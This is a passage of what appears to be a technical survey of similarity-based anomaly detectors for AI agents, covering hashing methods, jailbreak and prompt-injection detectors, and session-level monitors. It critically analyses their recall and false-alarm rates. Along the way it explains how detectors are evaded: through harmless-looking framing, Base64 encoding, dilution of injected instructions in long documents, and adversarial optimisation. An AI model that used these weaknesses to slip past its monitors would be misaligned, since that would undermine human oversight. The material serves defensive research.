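μ' = (nμ + Σ_j (2A_j + 1)/L) / (n + 1)

For each bucket it enters, the added item raises the scores of the A_j items already there by 1/L each and contributes (A_j + 1)/L through its own score. An operator can remove an old item by subtracting 1 from each of its counters and adjusting μ, which would be useful when an agent's work changes. But the operator must know which counters the item used, and ACE does not store this.

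### What the average count measures

The count in a new item's bucket is a sum of zeros and ones, with a one for each baseline item that landed in the same bucket. Baseline item i does so with probability p_i^K, because all K bits must agree. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the items' collisions are related to each other. Averaging over L arrays leaves this expectation unchanged, so

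E[score(q)] = Σ_i p_i^K = Σ_i (1 − θ_i/π)^K

An identical item adds 1 to the expected score. With K = 15, an item at 30 degrees adds about 0.065, roughly 28 times as much as one at 60 degrees, which adds about 0.0023. An item at right angles adds 0.00003, but 100,000 of them add about 3, so a larger baseline may need a larger K here too, although each additional bit doubles the number of counters.

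The score therefore measures how crowded an item's surroundings are, whereas a nearest-neighbour detector measures how far away the closest examples are. If a legitimate task has three stored examples, a new session of it scores about 3 even if it is identical to all of them, while a session of a common task may score in the thousands. An operator who sets the threshold relative to the average could flag the rare task every time. T-stide, the variant of stide that treated rare windows as suspicious, had a similar weakness.

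Suppose the mail assistant's baseline held 100 copies of session 1, with each session represented by its call counts. Another copy of session 1 would score 100, as would session 4. Session 2 would score about 19 and session 3 about 1. A threshold of 10 would usually separate sessions 2 and 3, but session 2 is far below the average even though it is harmless.

Repetition also makes the estimate less reliable. In each array, all 100 copies land in the same bucket, so session 2's bucket contains either 100 items or none. The standard deviation of its score is about 5.5, ten times what it would be if the 100 items collided independently. Luo and Shrivastava argue that collisions in real data mostly offset one another. In their tests on 50 randomly chosen items from each of three data sets, ACE's estimates were closer to the true sum than estimates from the same number of randomly sampled items.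 But they name exact duplicates as an exception, and an agent doing routine work may produce many of them, especially if the representation includes only tool names.

### Accuracy, speed and memory

Luo and Shrivastava compared ACE with 11 other detectors on three public data sets. The first records radiator positions in a NASA space shuttle and has 34,987 items, including 879 anomalies. The second describes 50,000 photographs of small objects by their colours, with 1,508 anomalies. The third, KDD-Cup99 HTTP, has 596,853 records of simulated web traffic, with 1,055 labelled anomalies. Every detector flagged items whose scores were more than one standard deviation from the mean in the anomalous direction.

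The rates below are calculated from the published counts and compare ACE with the k-th-neighbour distance of Ramaswamy and colleagues and with the local outlier factor.

| Data set | Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | ACE | 31% | 19% | 0.8 s |
| Shuttle | k-th-neighbour distance | 56% | 13% | 12 s |
| Shuttle | Local outlier factor | 43% | 12% | 14 s |
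| Photographs | ACE | 23% | 14% | 1.3 s |
| Photographs | k-th-neighbour distance | 30% | 10% | 63 s |
| Photographs | Local outlier factor | 34% | 8% | 72 s |
| Web traffic | ACE | 38% | 3.7% | 23 s |
| Web traffic | k-th-neighbour distance | 35% | 2.5% | 1,484 s |
| Web traffic | Local outlier factor | 50% | 2.1% | 1,814 s |

ACE was about 15, 44 and 61 times faster than the fastest competitor on the three data sets. The speedup grew with the size of the data set, as expected if ACE's scoring time doesn't depend on the number of stored items. Part of the speedup may come from the programming language, since ACE was written in C++ and ten of the competitors in Java. Luo and Shrivastava say this makes a direct comparison unfair but expect the effect to be small.

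The local outlier factor caught more anomalies than ACE, with fewer false alarms, on all three data sets, though Luo and Shrivastava call ACE's accuracy competitive. On the web traffic, only 406 of ACE's 22,160 alerts were correct, a precision of 1.8%. They suggest that a more sophisticated detector could filter out the false alarms, but a detector that checks only ACE's alerts can't recover the 62% of anomalies that ACE missed.

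These figures don't establish how well ACE ranks items, because they come from a single threshold rule that may suit some scores better than others. The detectors also scored the same data they had learned from, including the anomalies. An operator with a clean baseline and a threshold set on held-out sessions might get different results.

ACE's speed advantage also matters less for agents than for network traffic. On the largest data set, the k-th-neighbour search took about 2.5 milliseconds per item and ACE took about 0.04. Neither would noticeably delay an agent session that runs for a minute. Hashing becomes more useful when a platform monitors many agents at once, or when every session produces hundreds of windows to check.

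ACE's low memory use may be a stronger argument for it. With two bytes per counter, the 50 arrays take about 3.3 megabytes whatever the size of the baseline, so they can fit in a processor's fast cache. The web-traffic data alone take about 165 megabytes. But a two-byte counter can only reach 65,535, so an agent that repeats one session more often than that would need larger counters.

ACE stores only counts, so it also doesn't need to retain the private messages in an agent's sessions. Luo and Shrivastava propose adding random noise before taking the signs to provide a formal privacy guarantee, but they don't test how this affects accuracy. However, ACE can't show an investigator the closest normal session, which would often help explain an alert.

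### Hash trees and pruned searches

LSHiForest uses hash functions to build trees instead of arrays of counts. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Wireless Sensor Anomaly Detection based on Data Stream in Edge Computing*, describe how it works. Each tree starts with a random sample of the data, usually between 64 and 1,024 items. One hash function splits the sample into groups, another splits each group again, and so on until every item is alone or the tree reaches a height limit. An unusual item tends to separate from the rest after few splits. With t trees, its score is

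AS(x) = (1/t) Σ_i 2^(−h_i(x)/μ_i)

Here h_i(x) is the number of splits on the item's path through tree i, and μ_i adjusts for the size of the sample. Shorter paths give scores closer to 1.

ACE always uses K bits, however crowded a region is. LSHiForest keeps splitting crowded groups and stops early in sparse ones, so it adapts better to data of uneven density. But it builds each tree from a small sample, which can leave out rare legitimate work. A task that accounts for one session in 10,000 would be missing from at least 90% of the trees.

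Yang and colleagues adapted the method to continuous sensor data from a greenhouse by updating the trees each time a fixed number of new readings arrived. An operator could do the same for an agent whose work changes, but a long enough attack would become part of the model.

Other detectors use LSH only to reduce the number of items that need a full comparison. Yang and colleagues describe one that removes items sharing buckets with many others, since these are probably normal, and then looks for outliers among the rest. It uses real distances for the final decision, so it can be more accurate than a count. But it has to store the data and several hash tables, and it may remove an anomaly that lands in a crowded bucket by accident.

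### How close this comes to agents

The closest published application to agents identifies their software components. In *Per-Component Skill Identity*, Liu, Wu and Li (2026) use SimHash to fingerprint skills, which are bundles of instructions, code and tool declarations that an agent loads to gain a new ability. They compute separate embeddings for the instructions, code and tools, then reduce each to 320 bits. A complete fingerprint takes at most 120 bytes, and the similarity of two components is the share of their bits that match.

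The fingerprints are good at recognising altered copies. In a test with 50 skills that a language model had rewritten, they matched 49 or 50 to the originals, depending on the run, but the test had only ten unrelated pairs to check for false matches. A benchmark of 906 skills included 360 malicious ones that researchers had generated by altering benign skills. Of these, 335 closely matched a benign skill, compared with only three of 44 malicious skills found in the wild.

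These results are discouraging for anomaly detection. Based on the published counts, flagging every skill without a close benign match would give a recall of 16% and a false-positive rate of 93%. Most benign skills in the benchmark were unlike one another, while most malicious ones were modified copies. Liu, Wu and Li instead tested a form of misuse detection, which flagged skills that resembled known malicious ones. At its best threshold, it had a recall of 81% and a false-positive rate of 32%. A separate method that checks a skill's behavior against its description had a recall of 97.8% and a false-positive rate of 7.2%. The fingerprints compare the contents of skills and do not record what an agent does with them.

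Their measurements suggest a problem with using ACE on embeddings. Unrelated components had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, compared with 0 for vectors at right angles. A similarity of 0.54 corresponds to agreement on about 68% of bits. With K = 15, each unrelated item at that similarity would add about 0.003 to an ACE score, so a completely unfamiliar input would score about 300 against a baseline of 100,000 items. Rare but legitimate inputs would be hard to distinguish from that background.

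*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) measures how far the configuration files of coding agents have drifted from a stored version, using the Jaccard similarity of their words. It computes the similarity exactly, because this takes little computation for a single file, and describes MinHash as suitable for finding near-duplicates in a large collection. It doesn't test whether greater drift in a file leads to different behavior.

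*AgentAssay* (2026) does represent what agents do at runtime. It turns each trace into 14 numbers, including how often the agent used each tool and how long the trace was. SimHash could be applied to these vectors, but *AgentAssay* uses them in software testing to detect when a new version of an agent behaves differently, not to distinguish attacks from normal sessions.

No published detector appears to apply LSH to sequences of tool calls. The mail-assistant calculations illustrate the method on invented sessions, and nobody has measured how often real agent sessions would collide.

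## Prompt detectors: comparing an input with benign and malicious examples

A monitor of tool calls can react only after an agent has begun to act. Checking the text that the agent reads could stop an injected instruction earlier. That text comes from user requests, retrieved documents and the results of tool calls. For example, a mail assistant might read a request to answer a client, a stored price list and the client's last message, which an attacker could have written.

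Users can also attack a language model with a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to make the model produce something its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. Most published tests of prompt detectors use jailbreaks, so their results apply only indirectly to instructions planted in documents.

### From text to vectors

An embedding model splits a text into tokens, computes a vector for each token that reflects the tokens around it, and combines these into one vector for the whole text. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that averages the token vectors and scales the result to length 1, which gives a vector of 384 numbers for any text, long or short.

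Cosine similarity, which Liao and Vemuri applied to counts of system calls, is easy to compute for vectors of length 1 because it equals their dot product, Σ x_i y_i. For these vectors, it is related to straight-line distance by ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y), so a similarity of 1 means a distance of 0, and a similarity of 0.5 means a distance of 1. Because distance falls as similarity rises, the nearest neighbour is the same by either measure, and an operator can use whichever is more convenient.

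### Nearest neighbours for unfamiliar images

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) brought the nearest-neighbour score to neural-network embeddings, using it to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which are images unlike those a classifier had learned from. They stored the normalised embedding of every training image and scored a new image by its distance to the k-th closest, the same score that Ramaswamy and colleagues used. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, using only familiar images to choose it.

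In one experiment, the baseline was 50,000 small photographs and k was 50. With embeddings from an ordinary classifier, the detector flagged an average of 71% of images from five other collections, at a false-positive rate of 5%. Training the classifier to place images of the same class close together raised that average to 89%. Even with these embeddings, the detector flagged 61% of images from a harder collection.

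Sun and colleagues attribute these results to normalising the vectors and to an embedding space in which normal data form compact groups. They trained their network on the normal images. An operator who uses a general-purpose text embedding model lacks that advantage, so the same score would probably work less well on prompts than it did on images.

### Far from benign examples or near known attacks

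A prompt detector can compare an input with benign examples and flag it if it's too far from them, or compare it with known attacks and flag it if it's too close. The two methods are easy to confuse because both use nearest neighbours and often the same embedding model. But when an input is unlike any of the examples, the first method flags it even if it's harmless, while the second lets it through even if it's an attack.

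| Input | Detector with benign examples | Detector with known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A new kind of attack | Flags it if it is unlike the benign examples | Misses it if it is unlike the known attacks |
| A reworded known attack | Flags it if it is unlike the benign examples | Flags it if the two vectors stay close |
| A harmless request on a new topic | Flags it wrongly | Usually passes it |
| A harmless question about attacks | Passes it if the baseline has similar questions | May flag it wrongly |

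Only a detector that compares inputs with benign examples performs anomaly detection. Matching inputs to known attacks is misuse detection, although comparing vectors tolerates more rewording than a list of forbidden phrases. If a company's mail assistant starts to handle insurance claims, a detector that uses benign examples may flag every message about insurance until someone updates those examples, whereas a detector that uses known attacks probably would not flag them.

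Adding benign examples also has the opposite effect to adding attack examples. At a fixed threshold, a new benign example can only reduce the number of flags, because it can only bring an input's nearest benign neighbour closer. A new attack example can only raise an input's highest similarity to an attack, so it can add both correct and false flags.

### A codebook of 13,811 unsafe prompts

Models that refuse a harmful request in English sometimes comply with its translation. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether a detector that compares inputs with English examples of attacks could catch attacks in other languages.

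Their codebook is a fixed list of unsafe English prompts. The group started with 15,237 prompts from a public data set and removed duplicates, very short prompts and malformed ones. They kept a prompt if at least one of two safety classifiers also judged it unsafe, which left 13,811. A multilingual embedding model, BGE-M3, turned each into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The score of a new prompt x is its highest cosine similarity to any codebook entry c:

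s(x) = max over c of cos(x, c)

The detector blocks the prompt if s(x) reaches a threshold τ. Alanova and colleagues chose τ to catch as many attacks as possible while flagging at most 1% of harmless prompts.

They tested it on four data sets, in English and in machine translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Two systems produced the translations, which is why the results below include ranges.

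| Data set | English | Russian | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prompt-injection-safety | 25.6% | 22.2% | 21.6–22.8% | 20.1–21.1% |
| safe-guard-prompt-injection | 91.9% | 82.9–85.3% | 80.1–87.7% | 78.5–82.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 14.0–18.0% | 17.0–21.0% | 17.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 3.3% | 5.2–5.8% | 4.5–5.3% | 6.1–6.4% |

*Recall at a false-positive rate of about 1%.*

Translation affected detection far less than the choice of data set did. On the second data set, where attacks follow familiar templates, the detector still caught about four in five after translation. Aegis 2.0 covers many kinds of unsafe content in varied wording, and the detector caught at most 7% of it in any language. Two other embedding models caught at most 7.3%.

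The low recall on prompt-injection-safety is more surprising, because the codebook came from that data set's training portion. Its harmless prompts must often lie close to the attacks too, since keeping false positives near 1% required a threshold of about 0.79, compared with 0.68 on safe-guard-prompt-injection. A threshold chosen on one organisation's traffic could therefore give very different results on another's.

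Alanova and colleagues also propose a single threshold of 0.66 for all languages. Their experiment on codebook size, which seems to use that threshold, produced many false positives. With the full codebook, the detector caught 98% of the English attacks in prompt-injection-safety but flagged 80% of the harmless prompts. With a quarter of the codebook, or about 10,000 fewer attack examples, it caught 95% of the attacks and flagged 63% of the harmless prompts.

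The group then placed the detector in front of three language models and counted successful jailbreaks. On prompt-injection-safety, these fell by 96% on average. The detector can't have been running at a 1% false-positive rate, because at that rate it catches only about a quarter of attacks. For Russian prompts sent to one model, the published figures imply that only eight of 500 attacks got past the detector. The codebook experiment caught 82% of the same kind of attack while flagging 44% of harmless prompts, so the stricter setting used here probably blocked at least 44% of harmless prompts. On Aegis 2.0, successful jailbreaks fell by only 19%.

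Alanova and colleagues conclude that a codebook can serve as a lightweight first filter but not as the only defence. They suggest regularly adding missed attacks to the codebook. This would help detect later copies of those attacks, but would also cause more false positives unless the operator raises the threshold.

### Ranking benign neighbours layer by layer

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, use both benign and malicious examples. Their detector, MTK, uses the vectors that a language model computes while processing a prompt. The model has a series of layers, each of which turns one set of token vectors into another. MTK takes the last token's vector at each layer because it reflects the whole prompt.

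A jailbreak often consists of a harmful request and text designed to get the model to comply. Zhang and colleagues found that such prompts tend to resemble plainly harmful requests in the model's middle layers and harmless ones in its later layers. A detector that examines only one layer could miss this change, so MTK tracks the prompt across all layers.

1. Run 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts through the model, and store their vectors at every layer.
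2. Run the new prompt through the model. At each layer, sort the 1,600 reference prompts by distance from it.
3. Find the ten nearest benign prompts in this order and average their positions.
4. Put the averages from all layers into one list, and score it with an isolation forest that has learned only from benign prompts. Like LSHiForest, an isolation forest gives high scores to items that separate after few random splits.
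5. Flag the prompt if its score exceeds a chosen percentile of benign scores.

If the ten closest prompts at some layer are all benign, their positions are 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If 20 malicious prompts are closer than any benign one, the ten closest benign prompts are at positions 21 to 30 and the average is 25.5. The malicious prompts are necessary even though the isolation forest is never trained on them as examples of attacks, because without them every input would score 5.5 at every layer.

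With ranking, a harmless prompt on an unfamiliar subject can be far from everything in the collection and still rank low, as long as the benign prompts are closer to it than the malicious ones. A new attack can also rank low if it is closer to the benign prompts.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten jailbreak methods on Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, four small models from 2023 and 2024 with seven or eight billion parameters each. MTK had an average AUROC of 0.94 and was the best of eight detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of method and model. Its lowest AUROC was 0.835, for one attack on Vicuna.

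The operating rates are more informative. These are for GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request.

| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 1% | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 19% | 74% | 90% | 93% | 95% |

At the 1% false-alarm rate that Alanova and colleagues aimed for, MTK still catches about three quarters of these attacks. It would miss most of them if an operator needed fewer than one false alarm per thousand prompts.

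The group also tested the detectors on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a request for a bomb-shaped cake. With thresholds that flagged about 5% of ordinary prompts, MTK flagged 2% of these harmless prompts and caught 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2. A competing detector that uses another language model to judge prompts flagged 55% of the harmless ones. MTK had an advantage because 200 of its 800 benign references came from the same collection of alarming but harmless prompts. Giving the competitors such examples reduced their false positives in most cases, but often reduced recall too.

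The attacks also overlap, because all the test jailbreaks and about a third of the malicious references started from requests in AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. When Zhang and colleagues built the reference collection from other sources, the AUROC ranged from about 0.82 to 0.93, depending on the combination of sources. MTK therefore does not depend entirely on the overlap, but a real attacker's requests may be less similar to the references than the test jailbreaks were.

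Attackers can also optimise a prompt to evade the detector. When they did, four other detectors caught between 0% and 28% of attacks, while MTK caught 76% on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna. The ranks change in steps, so an attacker can't follow their gradient directly and has to optimise a substitute. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a better substitute might succeed.

MTK's main practical limit is that it needs the model's internal vectors, which companies that sell access to a model over the internet generally don't provide. An operator whose agent is built on such a model couldn't use MTK as tested. The operator could in principle run a second, open model to compute the ranks, but that model's layers might not react to an attack aimed at the first.

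### Trained classifiers on embeddings

Reflex-Guard is a classifier trained on prompts labelled harmful or harmless. It learns a boundary between the two groups and doesn't measure how unusual a prompt is, so it is not an anomaly detector. Classifiers of this kind date from at least 2024. *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (Ayub and Majumdar, 2024) reported a best AUROC of 0.764 and found no clear separation between malicious and benign prompts in plots of their embeddings.

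Ahmed and colleagues trained seven classifiers on 13,000 harmful and 13,000 harmless prompts. Each estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful, with a default threshold of 0.25. At that threshold, the logistic-regression classifier had a recall of 94.7%. Its reported false-positive rate was 5.4%, but its published precision and recall imply a rate of about 8% on the test set described.

One of the seven was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which classifies a prompt by the labels of the five closest training prompts. It had the lowest recall, 86.0%, and the highest precision. On these data, at least, learning a boundary caught more attacks than looking up neighbours in the same embedding space.

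The best version of Reflex-Guard caught all 60 GCG prompts but none of the 60 DrAttack prompts, which hide a harmful request in a harmless-looking frame such as academic research. Ahmed and colleagues report that a threshold of 0.03 catches all 60 DrAttack prompts with no false positives, because no harmless test prompt scored above 0.027. This conflicts with their results at a threshold of 0.25. The same classifier had a precision of 95.2% there, so some harmless prompts must have scored above 0.25. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 would therefore probably produce some false positives.

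Reflex-Guard caught 7% of harmful prompts encoded in Base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits, and 100% after a preprocessing step decoded them. The decoding has to happen before embedding, because no detector can recover meaning from an embedding that doesn't capture it.

A false-positive rate of 5.4% per prompt is also worse for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent reads many inputs in a session. If it reads 20 harmless inputs and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.946^20, or 67%. At a rate of 1% per input, the chance is still 18%. When attacks are rare, nearly all alarms would be false.

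### Instructions hidden in emails

Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, come closer to an agent's situation by testing emails that contain injected instructions. Their detector, ZEDD, compares an email with a clean version of itself:

drift(x, x') = 1 − cos(x, x')

An injected instruction should move the email's vector away from the clean version's vector. Both versions have the same topic, so the comparison avoids the difficulty of new topics.

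On 51,603 pairs, half of them with an injected email, recall ranged from 82% to 95% depending on the embedding model, and the false-positive rate from 1.7% to 5.5%. Sekar and colleagues first trained the embedding models on labelled pairs of clean and injected emails, so the method learns from known attacks. They call it zero-shot because it needs no retraining for each new attack.

Two features of the test would be hard to reproduce in a working agent. The threshold is chosen to flag about half of all inputs, which suits the test data but not a normal inbox. The test also requires a clean version of each input, which nobody has for a message from a stranger. The idea is more practical for a document or web page that the agent has read before, because the operator can store the earlier version. But an honest author's edits would also cause drift.

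### Distances in many dimensions

Distances between random points become more alike as the number of dimensions grows, which is called distance concentration. The cosine similarity of two unit vectors with random directions in d dimensions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. In two dimensions the standard deviation is 0.71, so some pairs are close together and others are nearly opposite. In 1,024 dimensions it is 0.03, so about two thirds of all pairs lie between 1.39 and 1.44 apart, and a point's nearest neighbour is hardly closer than its farthest.

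Unlike random vectors, embeddings of real text cluster by subject, so they vary in far fewer directions than their number of dimensions suggests, and nearest neighbours remain useful. But the similarity scores can still fall within a narrow range. When Alanova and colleagues tested another embedding model, multilingual-e5-large, on Chinese translations of Aegis 2.0, about 98% of attacks and 99% of harmless prompts had a highest similarity between 0.77 and 0.88. The AUROC was 0.51, barely better than chance.

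A detector can still work when its scores are crowded together. The same model also gave high scores on safe-guard-prompt-injection, but it caught 95% of English attacks there with 1% false positives because the attacks consistently scored slightly higher. Crowding does make the false-positive rate sensitive to small changes in the threshold. On that data set, lowering the threshold from 0.874 to 0.867 nearly doubled the rate, to 1.9%. Similarity values from different embedding models aren't comparable, so an operator who changes the model has to set a new threshold.

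### Topic and authority

An embedding shows what a text is about much better than it shows whether the author has the authority to give an instruction. Suppose a user tells the mail assistant to forward the March invoices to an outside accountant, and a stranger's email later contains the same sentence. The two texts have identical vectors, so their cosine similarity is 1 and no threshold can separate them. If the baseline contains the user's request, the stranger's instruction will look normal.

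The experiments on jailbreaks show a milder form of this problem, in which detectors classify prompts by subject rather than intent. Zhang and colleagues report that harmless prompts with alarming words often land in the same region as harmful ones when a detector uses features from a single layer. One such detector flagged 32% of these harmless prompts at a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary prompts. DrAttack exploits the same weakness by placing a harmful request among harmless content.

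An operator can supply some of the missing information by keeping a separate baseline for each source. Instructions are normal in user requests but less common in price lists or weather reports, where a sentence telling the assistant to forward invoices would stand out. This works less well for email, because people often ask each other to forward things. Trajectory Guard and MCPShield, which embed whole sessions, can also use what the agent does after reading the text.

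Short injected instructions are also harder to detect in long documents because averaging dilutes them. Suppose an injected passage makes up 5% of a document's tokens, and its average token vector is perpendicular to that of the rest and equally long. The cosine similarity between the document with and without the passage is then 0.95 / √(0.95² + 0.05²), or about 0.999. Real embedding models don't combine texts this simply, since each token's vector depends on its neighbours, but the surrounding text still influences the document's embedding along with the injected passage. Splitting documents into short passages makes the instruction easier to find, though each additional passage is another chance for a false alarm.

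## Trajectory Guard and MCPShield: turning a whole session into one vector

An embedding model can turn each step of a session into a vector, using the tool name, the arguments and perhaps the result. To compare whole sessions, which differ in length, a detector has to combine these vectors. A harmful step can then get lost among the ordinary ones, much as a short instruction can in a long document.

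### Averaging the steps

The simplest way to turn a session into one vector is to average the vectors of its steps. Advani (2026) tried this first in *Trajectory Guard*, using 5,752 normal sessions from two public collections as training data. One collection records steps as short commands, such as "Check roaming charges", and the other as structured tool calls. To create anomalies, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into other normal sessions. In one altered session, an agent changing a customer's phone plan also searches for new applications to download. The test set contained 1,000 normal sessions and 836 altered ones.

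Advani reports the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when both precision and recall are high.

Three detectors learned what the averaged vectors of normal sessions look like. The first, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress and rebuild normal vectors, so a vector it rebuilds badly is unusual. The second, a one-class support vector machine (SVM), draws a boundary around the normal vectors. The third is an isolation forest, which MTK also uses.

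| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| One-class SVM | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Isolation forest | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Flagging every session in the test set would give a precision of 0.46, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.63. Two of the three detectors had a lower F1 than that, and their alerts were no more likely to be correct than flags placed on sessions at random. The variational autoencoder learned something useful, since its precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 8%.

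Advani also dismisses "similarity searches on off-the-shelf embeddings" as insufficient in the introduction, but reports no results for a nearest-neighbour detector. Averaging would probably weaken one too, though how much is hard to guess because the three detectors Advani did test differ so widely.

### How averaging hides one step

If one of n step vectors moves by a distance δ, the average moves by δ/n. In a session of 20 steps, moving one vector by a distance of 1, which is a large change for vectors of length 1, moves the average by only 0.05.

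Averages also vary less than single steps, which makes up for part of this loss. If normal steps are independent and typically lie at a distance of 1 from their common centre, the average of n such steps typically lies 1/√n from it. With four steps, the wrong step moves the average by 0.25, compared with a normal variation of 0.5. With 20 steps, it moves the average by 0.05, compared with 0.22. The ratio of the shift to the normal variation falls as 1/√n, so a wrong step stands out half as much in a session four times as long.

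Like call counts, an average discards the order of the steps. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) keeps some of the order by joining five vectors: the mean, the standard deviation, and the first, middle and last steps. Each has 768 numbers, so every session becomes a vector of 3,840 numbers. The paper uses these vectors to choose tests for coding agents, not to detect attacks. If the seventh of 20 steps were wrong, it would affect only the mean and the standard deviation.

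### Matching a session to its task

Advani next compared each session with the user's task, using a small embedding model trained to give a task and its own session similar vectors, and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. This contrastive training needs no anomalies, because sessions from other tasks provide the mismatches. F1 rose to about 0.82, but the model still didn't use the order of steps, and training on one recording format made it perform worse on the other.

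The final version, Trajectory Guard, adds a recurrent autoencoder. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time, compresses the step vectors into a single vector of 128 numbers. A second GRU tries to rebuild the original sequence from that vector. Another small network turns the task's embedding into 128 numbers as well, so the two can be compared. Training minimises a sum of two errors:

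L = max(0, d(v_t, v_s) − d(v_t, v_s′) + 1) + 0.5 · E

Here v_t is the vector of a task, v_s is the vector of its own session, and v_s′ is the vector of another task's session. The first term is zero when the task is closer to its own session than to the other by at least 1. E is the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt step vectors. A session that doesn't suit its task should have a large distance d(v_t, v_s), and one whose steps come in an unusual order or don't fit together should have a large E.

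On validation data, the first term alone gave an F1 of 0.82, the second alone 0.75, and the two together 0.92. The full model also had an F1 of 0.92 on the test set, where its precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 5%.

Trajectory Guard is an anomaly detector because it learns only from normal sessions, although it uses a trained network instead of distances to stored examples. However, Advani used labelled anomalies to set its threshold, choosing the value that gave the highest F1 on validation sessions, half of which GPT-5 had altered in the same way as the test sessions. An operator without such examples would have to set the threshold at a quantile of the scores for normal sessions, which might lower F1.

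The network takes 32 milliseconds per session on a graphics processor. Advani compares this with language models that read the session and judge it, the fastest of which took 557 milliseconds, about 17 times as long. On an ordinary processor, Trajectory Guard takes 161 milliseconds, so the fastest judge takes only about 3.5 times as long. The most accurate judge, Gemini Flash 1.5, had an F1 of 0.95, slightly higher than Trajectory Guard's.

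F1 fell from 0.96 for sessions of two to five steps to 0.87 for those of 11 or more. Advani attributes this to using only 128 numbers to describe each session, however long it is. The second GRU rebuilds long normal sessions less accurately, so more of them look anomalous.

Advani also tested the model on anomalies that GPT-5 had not generated. It caught 86% of 3,802 attacked sessions from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark for agents, and 92% of 184 failed sessions from Who&When, a collection of failures in multi-agent systems. But neither test included normal sessions, so a detector that flagged every session in an unfamiliar format would have scored 100% on both.

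### Scoring the most unusual step

A detector can avoid dilution by scoring every step separately and giving the session its highest step score:

s(session) = max over t of s(x_t)

Hofmeyr and colleagues did this with windows of system calls. A step at a distance of 1 from its nearest neighbour then contributes a score of 1, whether the session has 20 steps or 200. An investigator can also use the score to decide which step to examine.

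However, false alarms add up over the steps, as they do when a prompt detector checks many inputs. If the false-positive rate per step is p and the steps are independent, a harmless session of n steps is flagged with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1% per step, a harmless 50-step session has about a 39% chance of being flagged.

Real sessions are often longer. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) released records of about 4,300 sessions in which they and other developers used the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. The median session had 25 tool calls, but the mean was 101 because a few sessions were extremely long.

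| Tool calls in the session | Chance of a false alarm at 1% per call | Rate per call needed to keep it at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 (median) | 22% | 1 in 2,500 |
| 50 | 39% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 176 (90th percentile) | 83% | 1 in 17,500 |
| 1,438 (99th percentile) | Nearly 100% | 1 in 143,000 |

Steps in real sessions aren't independent. A session on an unfamiliar subject may contain many unusual steps, so false alarms would cluster in fewer sessions than the table shows. An operator can avoid assuming independence by finding the highest step score in each held-out normal session and setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. About 1% of normal sessions would then raise an alarm, but most of those sessions would be long. Separate thresholds for short and long sessions would spread the alarms more evenly. However, the threshold for long sessions would have to be higher, so a moderately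 unusual step could raise an alarm in a short session but not in a long one.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested a monitor that flags a session if any step looks wrong. A language model reviews each step, so the monitor is not a similarity detector. On one benchmark, it wrongly flagged 22% of harmless sessions with one language model and 31% with another. Some of those sessions were designed to be hard to tell from attacks.

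Step scores are easier to use when the operator already knows that something went wrong. *TripletAD* (2026) describes a detector that learns from a few labelled anomalies and then looks for the step that caused a failure. Every test session contained one inserted error, so the detector could pick the step with the highest score without needing a threshold, and longer sessions could not cause more false alarms. Its accuracy matched or exceeded that of language-model judges, which found the right step in up to 73.9% of text sessions. Scoring a step took 0.17 milliseconds once its embedding was available. An operator could use such a detector to investigate sessions that another detector has flagged.

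### MCPShield: labelled sessions and new tasks

*MCPShield* (Zavrak, 2026), a later version of *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, describes classifiers trained on sessions labelled as benign or attacked. MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. MCPShield performs misuse detection, because it learns from known attacks, but it is relevant here because Zavrak compared several ways of representing the same sessions.

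The main data set was RAS-Eval, this time including its normal sessions. It has 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions from 80 tasks, such as managing files or searching the web. The attacker altered both the arguments and the results of tool calls in 82% of the attacks, and only one of the two in the rest.

Zavrak represented each tool call in two ways. The metadata version contains the tool's name, the length of the result, and a hash of the arguments, which shows whether they are identical to earlier ones but not what they mean. The content version contains an embedding of the arguments and another of the result, 768 numbers in total. Zavrak connected two calls if they were consecutive or if text from one call's result appeared in the other's arguments. A graph neural network, which passes information between connected calls, then classified the session.

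Zavrak's results depended heavily on how the data was split. A random split puts sessions of the same task in both the training and test data, while a task-disjoint split keeps every test task out of training.

| Representation | AUROC, random split | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
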